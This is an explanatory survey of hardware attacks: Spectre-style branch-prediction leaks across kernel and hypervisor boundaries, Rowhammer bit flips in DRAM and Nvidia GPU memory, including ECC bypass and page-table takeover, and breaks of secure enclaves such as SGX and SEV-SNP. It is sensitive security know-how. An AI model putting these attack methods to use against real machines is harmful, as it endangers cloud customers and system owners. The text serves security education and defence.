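Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, found that later hardware fixes had cut the slowdown from mitigations tenfold for programs that use the operating system heavily, but had hardly changed it for JavaScript.

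### Branch History Injection

By 2021, Linux on newer Intel processors relied on automatic partitioning instead of retpolines. The partition separated branch destinations learned in programs from those learned in the kernel. Barberis, Frigo and colleagues pointed out in *Branch History Injection* (2022) that it did not separate the history of recent branches, which the predictor also uses to choose a destination.

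A program could therefore run a chosen series of branches and then make a system call. It could no longer insert its own destination, but the branch history it left could make the predictor select the wrong kernel destination. The VUSec group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam read memory from a fully patched Linux kernel on Intel processors at 160 bytes per second. Arm's partitioning had the same weakness.

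The demonstration used a Linux feature called eBPF, which let ordinary users run small programs inside the kernel. Linux developers then disabled eBPF for ordinary users, but other researchers showed that the attack could work without it, according to *TONTOU* (2026), by Trujillo and Yan of MIT. Intel now recommends clearing the branch history on each entry to the kernel or, on newer processors, using a hardware setting that isolates it.

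Barberis and colleagues had recommended going back to retpolines as the only practical defense for the foreseeable future. Retpolines depend on return instructions being safe, but another attack, Retbleed, soon showed that on some Intel and AMD chips an attacker could mislead the prediction of those instructions too.

### Training Solo

In 2025, Wiebing and Giuffrida showed in *Training Solo* that even a perfect partition that covered the history and had no hardware mistakes would not be enough, because an attacker can get the kernel to train its own predictor. Linux lets ordinary programs supply simple filters for network packets or system calls, which the kernel then runs. The resulting predictions belong to the kernel, so the partition does not block them.

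The attack leaked kernel memory at 1.7 kilobytes per second on Lunar Lake, then Intel's newest generation, and at 17 kilobytes per second on Intel's 10th and 11th generations. Some forms of the attack also affected Arm processors. AMD's two latest designs, Zen 4 and Zen 5, were not suitable targets because they did not speculatively execute past indirect branches in the kernel when their partitioning feature was on.

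The faster attack used a hardware flaw that the pair had found. On some Intel chips, ordinary branches with a fixed destination could influence the predictions for indirect branches, and the predictor flush did not erase these predictions. The flaw also let a guest read hypervisor memory at 8.5 kilobytes per second on a 10th-generation chip. Intel issued microcode updates that fixed the flush, according to VUSec's *Training Solo* website. The wider response included new processor instructions and changes to operating systems and hypervisors.

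Other researchers found faults in Intel's implementation of these defenses. Wikner (2024), in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, described a microcode error that left some return predictions in place after a flush. Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, in *Branch Privilege Injection*, found that Intel's predictor records branch outcomes slightly late. If the processor enters the kernel in the meantime, the predictor can label a prediction trained by a program as the kernel's. A manufacturer can hope to correct such errors, but the self-training attacks would remain possible even if the hardware separated programs from the kernel exactly as intended.

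### VMScape

On a cloud server, the guest and the host each have their own kernel and programs. With the VMScape guest-to-host attack, a team at ETH Zurich showed that processors did not fully separate these four contexts. A guest could influence predictions in QEMU, the host program that imitates the guest's devices.

The attack worked on AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and on Intel's older Coffee Lake. On a Zen 4 machine, the team read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second and exposed disk encryption keys, according to the paper's abstract in Semiconductor Engineering (2025). OODA Loop's *VMScape* reported that extracting the keys took about 18 minutes. Zen 4 and Zen 5 had blocked Training Solo by not speculating in the kernel, but this did not protect a host program outside the kernel.

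Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) said that existing defenses could stop the attack and that Intel engineers had helped Linux developers apply them to programs like QEMU. Linux now flushes the predictor after a guest stops running and before such a program resumes. The overhead is typically about 1%, according to Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI*. It is low partly because the hypervisor's kernel code can handle many of a guest's requests without involving QEMU.

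### The gap between cleaning and use

Flushing and partitioning both put the predictor into a safe state before a sensitive branch uses it, which always leaves a gap, even if it is only a few instructions long. Trujillo and Yan found that an attacker could interfere in that gap from an ordinary program with a timer.

An interrupt makes the processor stop what it is doing and run a handler in the kernel. Programs can set timers that cause interrupts, and an interrupt can arrive at almost any moment, including just after the kernel has cleaned the predictor. The handler's branches then change the predictor again. Defenders had treated this as random noise, but the researchers could use it in the attack.

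The researchers tested two Intel and two AMD processors and caused wrong predictions in the kernel on chips from both companies. Their complete attack was on AMD's Zen 2, where Linux puts a safe destination into the return predictor just before every return. They read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with about 92% accuracy. In 5 of 10 attempts, they also located the file that holds the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. An attempt took 18 minutes on average. On Intel, they caused the wrong predictions in a kernel module they had written themselves, which is weaker evidence of a practical attack.

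The researchers told AMD and Intel about the problem in February 2026 and published in August. AMD planned a kernel patch. Intel paid a bonus but did not think a fix was necessary, since exploiting the problem "depends on many factors". Arm, whose processors use similar defenses, classed the attack as "passive leakage", which it does not actively protect against.

Cleaning the return predictor again after each interrupt should stop the attack on AMD. The equivalent step on older Intel chips, clearing the branch history after every interrupt, might help the attacker, because the history would be in the same state each time and the wrong prediction would be easier to reproduce. Blocking interrupts whenever the kernel runs would make the machine respond too slowly.

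### Branch Target Reuse

Web browsers and other software often contain a just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions while the program runs. The compiler deletes instructions it no longer needs and later puts new ones in the same memory. The processor ensures that it ends up running the new instructions, but it doesn't always erase predictions based on the old ones.

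VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026), announced in September, uses these leftover predictions in an attack. The processor follows an outdated prediction and jumps into the middle of the new code, perhaps just past a security check. It may also treat part of a stored number as an instruction. The error resembles the use-after-free behind Januscape, but here a prediction outlives the deleted object, and the processor follows it only speculatively.

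VUSec built two complete attacks on the Linux kernel, which compiles the packet and system-call filters that Training Solo also used. On recent Intel processors, the attacks read arbitrary memory at 8 bytes per second. OpenNET's *BTR* (2026) reported that they could obtain the administrator's password hash in three to five minutes on a standard installation of Ubuntu 24.04. Reading a 100-byte record at this speed takes about 13 seconds, so most of the three to five minutes is presumably spent finding it.

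The results for other software were less complete. In Firefox, predictions survived on Intel processors, and VUSec estimated a leak of tens of bytes per second, but a working attack from a web page would need more research. The group also tested GraalVM, an Oracle system that can run untrusted programs and uses arithmetic like V8's to keep their reads in range. Speculation could skip that arithmetic, but GraalVM's own background activity erased the predictions before the researchers could use them.

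The processor makers replied that software should use the predictor flush that already existed. Linux developers had published a repair in July 2026, two months before the announcement, under the number CVE-2026-64507. VUSec lists it as a response to this attack. On Intel and AMD machines, the kernel now avoids putting a new filter where an earlier one has run, and when it can't, it flushes the predictor on every core. This addresses the method behind both complete attacks. Because the repair does not change the processor, each of the other just-in-time compilers needs its own. Oracle has deployed one for GraalVM.

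### Is Spectre here to stay?

Mcilroy and colleagues argued that on the processors of 2019, no programming language could protect secret data from hostile code in the same process, a narrower claim than their title suggests. Making clocks less precise would not help, because an attacker can repeat an operation until the timing difference is large enough to measure. They recommended relying on the boundary between processes, which the hardware enforces.

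Cloudflare runs code from many customers inside shared processes and moves any program that behaves suspiciously into its own process. In 2026, researchers evaded that detection and leaked a login token from one of these programs over the network (eSecurity Planet, *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker*). Cloudflare improved the detection and added hardware-assisted isolation within each process. It found no sign that anyone had used the attack in the previous three years, according to The Hacker News (2026).

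The advice to rely on hardware boundaries was sound but optimistic. Branch History Injection, Training Solo, VMScape, the timer attack and the Linux attacks in Branch Target Reuse all crossed a boundary between a program and the kernel or between a guest and its host. Wikner's attack crossed the boundary between processes. These attacks usually need more preparation than the original ones, and most leak data far more slowly than the 10 kilobytes per second of 2018. Speeds haven't fallen steadily, though, since Training Solo reached 17 kilobytes per second. Even a few bytes per second is enough to steal a password hash or an encryption key.

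The formal argument shows that a machine has a timing channel if its hidden state affects its speed and programs can measure time. It doesn't show that a secret has to reach that hidden state during a wrong guess, so it leaves open whether fast processors must remain vulnerable to Spectre. Intel's newer processors no longer pass forbidden data to later instructions in the way Meltdown required, and AMD gave up one kind of speculation in the kernel and still sells fast chips. Designers can evidently remove particular leaks without slowing processors too much. Nobody has yet done so for every kind of guess in a mainstream processor, and programmers or compilers must still protect each vulnerable piece of code against the bounds-check attack.

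Formal proof may help with that work. *SpecIBT* (2026) presents a verified defense that builds on a feature of recent processors that restricts where indirect branches may land. The paper attributes many earlier failures to implementation mistakes, unclear descriptions of the attacker and overly optimistic assumptions. Its proof covers a model of the processor, and earlier defenders' models left out the branch history, the timer interrupt and the leftover prediction.

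## How does Rowhammer change memory a program may not write?

Rowhammer, a fault in memory chips, lets a program change data it has no permission to write, whereas attacks on speculative execution can read secrets but can't alter them. The program repeatedly reads memory it is allowed to use, and the electrical disturbance flips bits in nearby rows of the chip. The page tables permit these reads, so the processor doesn't block them.

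### Cells, rows and refresh

In DRAM chips, which make up a computer's main memory, each cell stores one bit in a capacitor, which is either charged or empty, and has a transistor that works as a switch. A wire called the wordline runs along each row of cells. To open a row, the chip raises the voltage on this wire, which turns on all the row's transistors and connects the cells to the amplifiers that read them. Reading drains the cells, so the amplifiers immediately write the charges back.

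The charge also leaks away by itself. Under the DDR3 standard, which was common in the early 2010s, a chip must hold its data for at least 64 milliseconds, and the memory controller refreshes every row within that time. Refreshing a row is electrically the same as opening it.

*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) explains why packing memory cells more tightly makes them less reliable. A smaller cell holds less charge, so a smaller leak can change its value. Cells that are closer together also interfere with each other more. Finally, manufacturing varies more at small sizes, which leaves more unusually weak cells.

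Each time a row opens and closes, the voltage on its wordline rises and falls, and some cells in the neighboring rows leak charge a little faster. If this happens often enough between two refreshes, a cell can lose its value. The next refresh then reads the wrong value and writes it back.

The physical cause of Rowhammer is still partly unsettled. Kim and colleagues suggested three possible causes: electromagnetic coupling between wordlines, unintended conductive bridges between cells, and energetic electrons that stray into neighboring rows. *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance* (Luo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2025) compared tests of real chips with detailed physical simulations and found that the results did not fully agree. It concluded that either the simulations leave out an important cause or the methods researchers use to work out a chip's internal layout don't fully work on modern memory.

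### Testing 129 memory modules

Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules (the small circuit boards that hold the chips) from three major manufacturers. They caused errors in 110 of them (85%), including every module made in 2012 or 2013. The earliest affected module was made in 2010. In the worst cases, about one cell in 1,700 was susceptible.

As few as 139,000 openings of one row were enough to flip a bit. The team's equipment could open a row every 55 nanoseconds, so this took

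139,000 × 55 ns ≈ 7.6 ms,

well within the 64 milliseconds between refreshes. To eliminate the errors in the most fragile modules, the team had to refresh them almost eight times as often.

Reading repeatedly from a row that stayed open caused no errors, which showed that the errors came from opening and closing rows. The team also caused bit flips on ordinary computers with Intel and AMD processors, using a program that had no special privileges.

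Kim and colleagues pointed out that the fault breaks two rules that software relies on. Reading should not change any data, and writing should change only the data at the address written. A proof like the one Fiedler and colleagues wrote for the ThunderX-1 server chip assumes both rules hold.

### One wrong bit in a page table

Intel filed patent applications about "row hammer" in 2012, but the industry may have considered it only a reliability problem. Seaborn and Dullien (2015) showed in a post for Project Zero, Google's security research team, that an ordinary program could use row hammer to take control of a computer.

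Page tables are stored in the same chips as other data. In the earlier example, a program's page 7 mapped to frame 300, which is 100101100 in binary. If the fifth bit from the right flips, the number becomes 100111100, or 316. The next time the program uses page 7, the processor finds a valid entry with valid permissions and gives the program frame 316.

If that frame holds another program's data, the attacker can read it and perhaps change it. The consequences are much worse if the frame holds one of the attacker's own page tables, because the attacker can then edit that table like any other data. The processor still enforces the table as designed, so the attacker can write new frame numbers into it and reach all of the machine's physical memory, including the kernel's.

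Most flips are useless to an attacker. For example, a flip may produce a frame number larger than the machine's memory. But Rowhammer tends to affect the same cells each time. *RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016) reported that more than 70% of the affected cells failed in each of ten tests. An attacker can therefore find out in advance which cells flip and whether they would be useful. This was not possible with the random hardware faults of Anderson's day.

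Seaborn and Dullien also broke out of Native Client, which Chrome used to confine programs written in machine code. Native Client checked a program's instructions before running them, and its security depended on those instructions not changing afterward. A flipped bit could turn an approved instruction into one that the check would have rejected. Google then made Native Client reject programs that contained an instruction the attack relied on. Operating systems could not block that instruction in ordinary programs, because processors gave them no way to disable it.

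Of the 29 laptops the pair tested, 15 had bit flips. They warned that their sample was too small to be representative, and that failing to flip a bit doesn't prove a machine is safe. They saw no flips on a few desktop computers, possibly because those machines had error-correcting memory.

Hypervisors don't prevent the problem either, because their page tables also sit in DRAM and neighboring rows may belong to different customers. Kim and colleagues warned that one virtual machine could corrupt another's memory.

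### Refreshing the neighbors

One response is to refresh all of the memory more often. Seaborn and Dullien could flip a bit on one of their laptops in less than five minutes, but after they updated its firmware, flipping one took almost 40. They suspected that the update had raised the refresh rate, which slowed the attack without stopping it. Extra refreshes also use power and keep the memory from doing other work.

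Kim and colleagues proposed refreshing only the rows at risk, chosen partly by chance. Each time a row closes, their method refreshes one of its two neighbors with a small probability *p*. The chance that a particular neighbor gets no refresh during *N* openings is

(1 − *p*/2)^*N*.

With *p* = 0.001 and *N* = 139,000, this is about 6 × 10⁻³¹. The method slowed programs by only 0.2% on average in the team's tests. It doesn't keep a list of rows, so there is no list for an attacker to overload.

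The protection is weaker on more fragile chips. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) later measured a threshold of about 12,000 openings in a graphics card's memory. With *p* still at 0.001, the formula gives a failure rate of about 0.25%, or one in 400 attempts. To reduce it, a designer would have to raise *p* and accept more refreshes.

Manufacturers instead adopted target row refresh, which tries to identify the rows under attack. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* explains that this defense counts accesses to a few rows and refreshes their neighbors when a count gets too high. It may run in the memory chip or the processor. Because it can track only a few rows at once, an attacker can get past it by hammering many rows.

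Each manufacturer had its own version of target row refresh, so analyzing them all was impractical. *TRRespass* (2020) presented a program that searched for effective access patterns without information about how a chip's defense worked. It found bit flips on modules the researchers had not analyzed and on memory made for mobile devices.

The TRRespass patterns accessed every row equally often, including decoy rows meant only to occupy the defense. Blacksmith, an attack from 2021, spent more of its accesses on the rows next to its target. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on graphics cards, notes that Blacksmith caused up to 550,000 bit flips per gigabyte of DDR4, the next generation of memory.

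DDR5 memory resisted these attacks better. *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) found that DDR5's version of target row refresh had far fewer gaps, spread over many refresh intervals. An attack had to stay in sync with thousands of refreshes, and earlier methods fell out of sync. The Phoenix attack detects when it has missed a refresh and corrects its timing. It flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 modules the team tested and gave an ordinary program full control of a standard desktop computer in as little as 109 seconds.

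All 15 modules came from SK Hynix, according to SecurityWeek, so the result is weak evidence about DDR5 from other companies. Tripling the refresh rate stopped Phoenix but slowed the machine by 8.4%.

### A counter for every row

Per-row activation counting is a newer standard that removes the need to guess which rows to watch. The chip keeps a count for every row and alerts the rest of the system when one row opens too often, so the neighbors can be refreshed in time. Decoy rows no longer help an attacker, because counting them doesn't displace any other row's count. Google helped write the standard, and Marazzi and colleagues consider a defense of this kind mandatory for future memory.

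Google reported that current DDR5 systems do not support counting row openings, and owners can't add the counters to existing chips with a software update. Designers also have to set the alarm below the number of openings at which the weakest cell fails, and that number has dropped a long way since 2014. Counting openings doesn't measure how long each one lasts, and Luo and colleagues describe a related fault, RowPress, in which keeping a row open for a long time flips nearby bits. Lin and colleagues note that researchers have not yet measured how much counting would slow graphics memory or how much storage it would need.

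Google also judged that memory encryption offers no valuable defense by itself. An attacker who flips an encrypted bit may not know what the result will be, but the data still changes. The system needs a cryptographic integrity check to detect the change.

### Why three flips can look like one

Many servers and professional graphics cards protect their memory with an error-correcting code (ECC), which uses extra bits to repair small errors. The usual kind can repair one flipped bit in each block of data and detect two.

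A very simple code with these properties stores every bit four times. A 0 becomes 0000 and a 1 becomes 1111. When the memory controller reads the four bits back, it accepts the majority value. If there is a tie, it reports an error. Suppose the correct value is 0:

| Flipped bits | Stored bits | What the controller does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | Accepts them | 0 |
| 1 | 0001 | Repairs them to 0000 | 0 |
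| 2 | 0011 | Reports an error it cannot repair | No value |
| 3 | 0111 | "Repairs" them to 1111 | 1, which is wrong |

After three flips, the stored bits differ from 1111 by one bit, so they look like a 1 with a single error. The controller changes the last correct bit and reports a successful repair.

Real codes use far fewer extra bits but have the same weakness. Any two valid patterns differ in at least four bits, so three flips can leave a block one bit away from the wrong pattern. Random faults rarely flip three bits in the same block, so these codes work well against ordinary errors.

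Kim and colleagues had already found that Rowhammer could do this. In their worst module, about 9.7 million blocks of 64 bits had one flip, 181,856 had two, 2,248 had three and 18 had four. They concluded that this kind of ECC was "not failsafe" against the fault. Other researchers later demonstrated attacks on servers with ECC memory.

### Bit flips on graphics cards

Graphics processors have their own memory, usually a type called GDDR or, in many data-center chips, HBM. GPUHammer was the first attack to flip bits in the memory of an Nvidia card. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar caused eight flips across the four sections of memory they tested on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory.

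Even one of these flips could ruin an AI model. A model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, are often stored as 16-bit floating-point values. Some of those bits hold an exponent, which sets the size of the number. Flipping the exponent's highest bit can multiply a small weight by 2¹⁶, turning 0.25 into 16,384 and distorting every calculation that depends on it.

The team demonstrated this on five image-recognition models. In the worst case, a single flip cut accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, about what random guessing would score with 1,000 categories. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same card, as customers of a cloud service might. Lin and colleagues also cite studies in which a few well-chosen flips made a model misbehave in a particular way rather than simply ruining it.

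Nvidia responded in July 2025 by recommending that owners turn on ECC. This was reasonable advice against GPUHammer, since all eight flips were single errors that ECC could repair. On the A6000, ECC took up 6.25% of the memory and could slow AI work by up to 10%.

In early April 2026, three research teams announced within two days that they could use a graphics card to take over the whole computer. Their attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, all corrupted the card's page tables. Entries in those tables can point to the computer's main memory, so an attacker who rewrites one may be able to reach the kernel.

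GDDRHammer and GeForge worked only if the IOMMU, which restricts devices' access to main memory, was off. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) notes that it was off by default in the machines' startup settings. GPUBreach worked even with the IOMMU on. GeForge also flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060, a consumer card. ECC blocked all three attacks.

### GPUThor

Earlier attacks on graphics cards made as many accesses to decoys as to the rows next to the target. GPUThor, which a University of Toronto team published in August 2026, applied Blacksmith's uneven access pattern to these cards. This was difficult because a graphics processor tends to merge repeated requests for the same data, so many accesses never reach the memory chip. The team got around this and caused far more bit flips than anyone had before.

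| Attack | Card | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

Lin and colleagues took the figures for earlier attacks from the original papers and measured their own attack with ECC off. On the A6000, also with ECC off, a complete takeover of the computer took them almost 22 hours with GPUHammer's method and about one minute with GPUThor's.

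With so many flips, several were likely to fall in the same block. The team inferred from later tests that Nvidia's ECC protects data in 16-byte blocks. With ECC still off, they found 387 places on the four cards where two bits flipped within 16 bytes, and 2 places where three did. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

The team could test ECC only on the A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not let customers turn it on. On the A6000, GPUThor caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, about one an hour. Each error stopped all work on the card until someone reset the card. Lin and colleagues estimated that an attacker could keep a cloud machine out of service for about 5.5 hours a day.

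The card also replaces the faulty row with a spare after each of these errors. In the team's test, it ran out of spares and reported itself as defective within 18 hours. A dishonest owner could use this to claim a free replacement.

One error on the A6000 went undetected. Three bits had flipped in the same block. ECC treated them as a single error and flipped a fourth bit, as in the toy code. Because the card counted this as a successful repair, the attacker's program kept running. The team used the error to corrupt a page table and take full control of the computer, even with the IOMMU on.

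Detected errors could be dangerous too. After finding one, the card let programs continue for about 10 milliseconds before stopping them, which was long enough for an attacker to use a corrupted page table and take over a computer whose IOMMU was off. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in places suitable for this attack.

With ECC on, Lin and colleagues demonstrated the takeover only on the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reported that it worked on all four cards. Finding suitable cells took about four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes. The team assumed that no other customer was using the card. Even so, ECC no longer prevents a takeover, though it did with the earlier attacks.

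### Nvidia's new advice and the cards at risk

Nvidia updated its guidance on August 21, 2026, and still recommends ECC. It also recommends turning on the IOMMU, monitoring the card for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing which users share it. CyberInsider (2026) advised administrators not to treat ECC as a complete defense. ECC is still worth using because it repairs most flips and makes an attack much slower.

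GPUThor causes many errors that ECC repairs, so monitoring can reveal an attack in progress. But Lin and colleagues found that the card's count of repaired errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand. They recommend stronger error correction and activation counting, both of which require new hardware.

GPUThor worked on four cards, all of which use GDDR6 memory and belong to Ampere, a generation of Nvidia processors introduced in 2020. But GDDR6 alone doesn't make a card vulnerable to this attack. The team found no bit flips on the A10, an Ampere data-center card with GDDR6, or on several newer GDDR6 cards, including the L4 and L40 data-center cards. They also found none on the RTX 4090, which uses GDDR6X, or the A30, which uses HBM2.

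The team tested one gigabyte of memory on each of these cards. They could not tell whether the chips were immune or had a different form of target row refresh that a better attack might defeat. TRRespass and Phoenix both flipped bits in memory that had resisted earlier attacks.

There is less evidence that Rowhammer works on the processors most used to train large AI models. GPUHammer caused no bit flips on an A100, which uses HBM2e memory. Lin and colleagues argue that an attacker could still take over an A100 by flipping three bits in one block, because its ECC has the same weakness, but neither study produced such flips on an A100. The A100 and later data-center chips can also confine a detected error to the program that caused it, which should prevent one customer from crashing another's work.

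The H100, a newer data-center chip, has additional error correction inside its HBM3 memory. In 2025, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar considered the H100 unaffected because this correction would probably hide single bit flips, but they warned that future attacks might flip several bits at once. Neither team's published tests included an H100.

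## What do secure enclaves promise, and how have they been broken?

Secure enclaves reverse the usual order of protection: the processor is meant to keep a program's data from the kernel, the hypervisor and the machine's owner, even though the program still depends on them for memory and processor time. An attacker targeting an enclave may control the host from the start, while a guest attacking a hypervisor has to gain that control first.

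Encryption can protect data on a disk or a network, but a server usually has to decrypt the data to search or analyze it. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes enclaves as a way to divide control among three parties: the cloud company runs the chip, the manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data.

### Encryption, isolation and attestation

Suppose a hospital wants to analyze patient records on a rented server. The server uses SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for protecting whole virtual machines, and the process works roughly like this:

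1. The host loads the hospital's virtual machine into memory. A small security processor on the chip, which runs only AMD's firmware, computes a hash of this starting software, called the measurement.
2. The virtual machine starts. The chip encrypts whatever the machine writes to its private memory, using a key that the host never receives.
3. The virtual machine asks for an attestation report. The security processor signs one that contains the measurement.
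4. The hospital checks the report. If it is satisfied, it sends the key that unlocks the patient records.

Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from overwriting the virtual machine's memory with nonsense or an old copy. AMD therefore added an ownership table, which records the owner of each page of physical memory and what that owner may do with it (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, *FABRICKED*, 2026).

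In the earlier example, the hypervisor's page table placed a guest's data in real frame 9,120. With SEV-SNP, the ownership table would assign that frame to the guest. If the hypervisor tried to write there, the processor would block the write, even if the hypervisor's own page table allowed it. The ownership table is also in main memory, so some of its entries have to protect the table itself.

The hospital's check in step 4 amounts to a rule:

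accept the report only if the signature leads back to the manufacturer **and** the measurement equals the expected value **and** the firmware versions are current.

The last condition depends on the manufacturer keeping its list of unsafe versions up to date. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, researchers in 2022 found vulnerable machines that still had trusted status months after the flaws became public.

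The attestation report also doesn't show which server produced it. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* described research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could relay a genuine server's report while the customer's data went to a different, compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected services including WhatsApp's Private Processing.

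### Four designs compared

Intel's older technology, SGX, protects part of a single program, while its newer one, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine, as SEV-SNP does. Nvidia's confidential computing extends a virtual machine's protection to a graphics processor.

| Design | What it protects | What the customer relies on | Attacks the vendor excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of a program | The processor, Intel's own enclaves, the protected code | Physical attacks on the memory connection |
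| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | The processor, Intel's TDX module and enclaves, the guest's software | Physical attacks on the memory connection |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | The processor and its microcode, the security processor's firmware, the guest's software | Physical attacks, known types of side channel |
| Nvidia | Work on a graphics processor | The graphics processor and its firmware, the protected virtual machine that uses it | Elaborate physical attacks, denial of service |

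SGX can keep the trusted computing base small, but programmers have to split their software into protected and unprotected parts. Protecting a whole virtual machine lets customers run existing software with few changes, though they then have to trust a complete guest operating system.

Intel also weakened memory encryption to protect larger areas of memory. The first SGX processors, made for PCs, could detect altered or outdated data. As Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *Poster: TEE.fail* (2026), Intel later raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte for servers. To do this, it adopted a simpler form of encryption and stopped protecting against outdated data.

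### Leaks inside the processor

Data has to be readable inside the processor, where caches and speculative execution can expose it. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues demonstrated this against SGX in *Foreshadow* (2018). Meltdown did not work directly on enclaves, because SGX returns a dummy value for a forbidden read instead of raising a fault. Foreshadow exploited page-table entries that marked an enclave's page as absent from memory. The processor should have stopped at such an entry, but it speculatively used the address left there and passed on any matching data from its nearest cache.

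The attacker had to run software on the same machine, and controlling the kernel made the attack more powerful. The team extracted the key that Intel's own enclave used to sign attestation reports. Intel released microcode that clears the nearest cache when the processor leaves an enclave, replaced the attestation keys, and fixed the flaw in later processors.

A malicious host is also well placed to use ordinary side channels, because it can limit interference by deciding what else runs and when. TDXRay, a set of tools that run on the host, traces which pages and cache lines a TDX virtual machine uses. AMD replied in a document also titled *TDXRay* (2026) that all the techniques involved were already known and outside SEV-SNP's threat model. It announced no new fix and advised programmers to write constant-time code.

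That advice is of limited use to the hospital, because its protected virtual machine contains an operating system, a database and analysis programs, none of which was written to be constant-time.

PowerHooK, from Graz University of Technology, uses the power readings that processors expose to software. These readings are too coarse to reveal much from a single operation, so the attack makes the processor speculatively repeat a piece of the victim's code, then averages the readings to reduce random noise. The team recovered bytes of encryption keys from protected virtual machines.

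AMD (2026) regarded PowerHooK as a new way to exploit known vulnerabilities. SEV-SNP has a setting that restricts or disables the hypervisor's access to the power readings, and AMD said this setting stops the attack. The company also recommended programming methods that resist power analysis.

### Faults during a calculation

An enclave can also fail if the processor miscalculates. *Plundervolt*, which Murdock, Oswald and colleagues disclosed in December 2019, exploited a feature that let privileged software lower an Intel processor's voltage. If the voltage was slightly too low, the processor kept running but sometimes got a multiplication or an encryption step wrong. The attacker needed administrator rights on the host but no physical access.

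A single faulty signature can reveal an RSA signing key. The public key contains a number *n*, the product of two secret primes, *p* and *q*. To save time, many programs calculate a signature separately for each prime and then combine the results. If only the calculation for *q* goes wrong, the correct and faulty signatures leave the same remainder when divided by *p*, so their difference is a multiple of *p*.

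For a toy key with *n* = 11 × 13 = 143, suppose the correct signature is 100 and the faulty one is 45. The difference is 55, and the largest number that divides both 55 and 143 is 11, so the attacker now has one of the secret primes. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, but computers can still find a common divisor quickly.

SGX's memory checks did not catch the error, because it arose inside the processor before the result reached memory. Intel's microcode and firmware updates disabled the voltage control on machines that use SGX, and attestation could confirm that the owner had installed them.

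StackWarp produced a different kind of fault on AMD processors. Programs keep short-term data, including the place to return to after a function ends, in an area of memory called the stack. The processor tracks the top of the stack with a pointer, and a component called the stack engine speeds up this tracking. Researchers at the German institute CISPA found that switching the stack engine on and off at the wrong moment could leave the pointer in the wrong place (Theobald, 2026, *StackWarp*).

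A program could then skip a password check or return to the wrong instruction. The researchers demonstrated attacks on the login program OpenSSH, the administrator command *sudo* and RSA keys. They did not need to decrypt the virtual machine's memory, because the machine's own instructions caused the harm.

The flaw affected AMD processors from Zen 1 (2017) to Zen 5 when two threads shared a core. The attacker needed control of the host. AMD released microcode that operators could load without restarting their machines.

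### Misrouted messages within a chip

The security processor on an AMD server reaches main memory through Infinity Fabric, a network that connects the parts of the chip. Registers in this network determine whether a request goes to memory or to a device. The motherboard's firmware sets some of those registers at startup, although AMD treats that firmware as untrusted in its threat model. The security processor is supposed to detect unsafe settings before it turns on SEV-SNP.

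Schlüter and colleagues at ETH Zurich found a gap in this check. Their attack, Fabricked, changed the routing while the security processor was filling in the ownership table. Its writes never reached the table, so the entries stayed as the hypervisor had left them, and SEV-SNP still started without an error. The mistake resembles the one in the ThunderX-1 server chip, where software could rewrite the rules of the filter meant to restrict it.

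By controlling the ownership table, the team could also control other protected records. One of them holds the setting for debug mode, in which the security processor will decrypt a virtual machine's memory for the hypervisor. A customer's attestation check would normally reveal that debug mode was on, but the team turned it on after the check.

The record was encrypted, so the team could not write a chosen value into it, but nothing checked whether someone had changed the encrypted data. Altered data decrypts to an effectively random value, so the debug bit has a 50% chance of being on. An attacker should therefore need two attempts on average, and the team needed 1.97 over 1,006 experiments. In another test, they replaced the measurement of a malicious virtual machine with that of a harmless one, and the security processor signed a report containing the false value.

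Fabricked needed control of the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware but no physical access. The team tested one Zen 5 server and did not try the attack on a commercial cloud. They found that it worked because the security processor did not confirm that the routing registers were locked, and because its memory requests followed the routing rules for devices first. They proposed locking the registers before SEV-SNP starts and correcting the routing order, but could not tell whether the second change would require new hardware.

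The team reported the flaw in August 2025, and the details became public in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* attributes the flaw to a missing check for the lock and directs customers to their server maker for updated firmware. AMD scored the severity at 5.9 out of 10, with a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality. The confidentiality rating seems too low, since the researchers used the altered table to read a virtual machine's memory.

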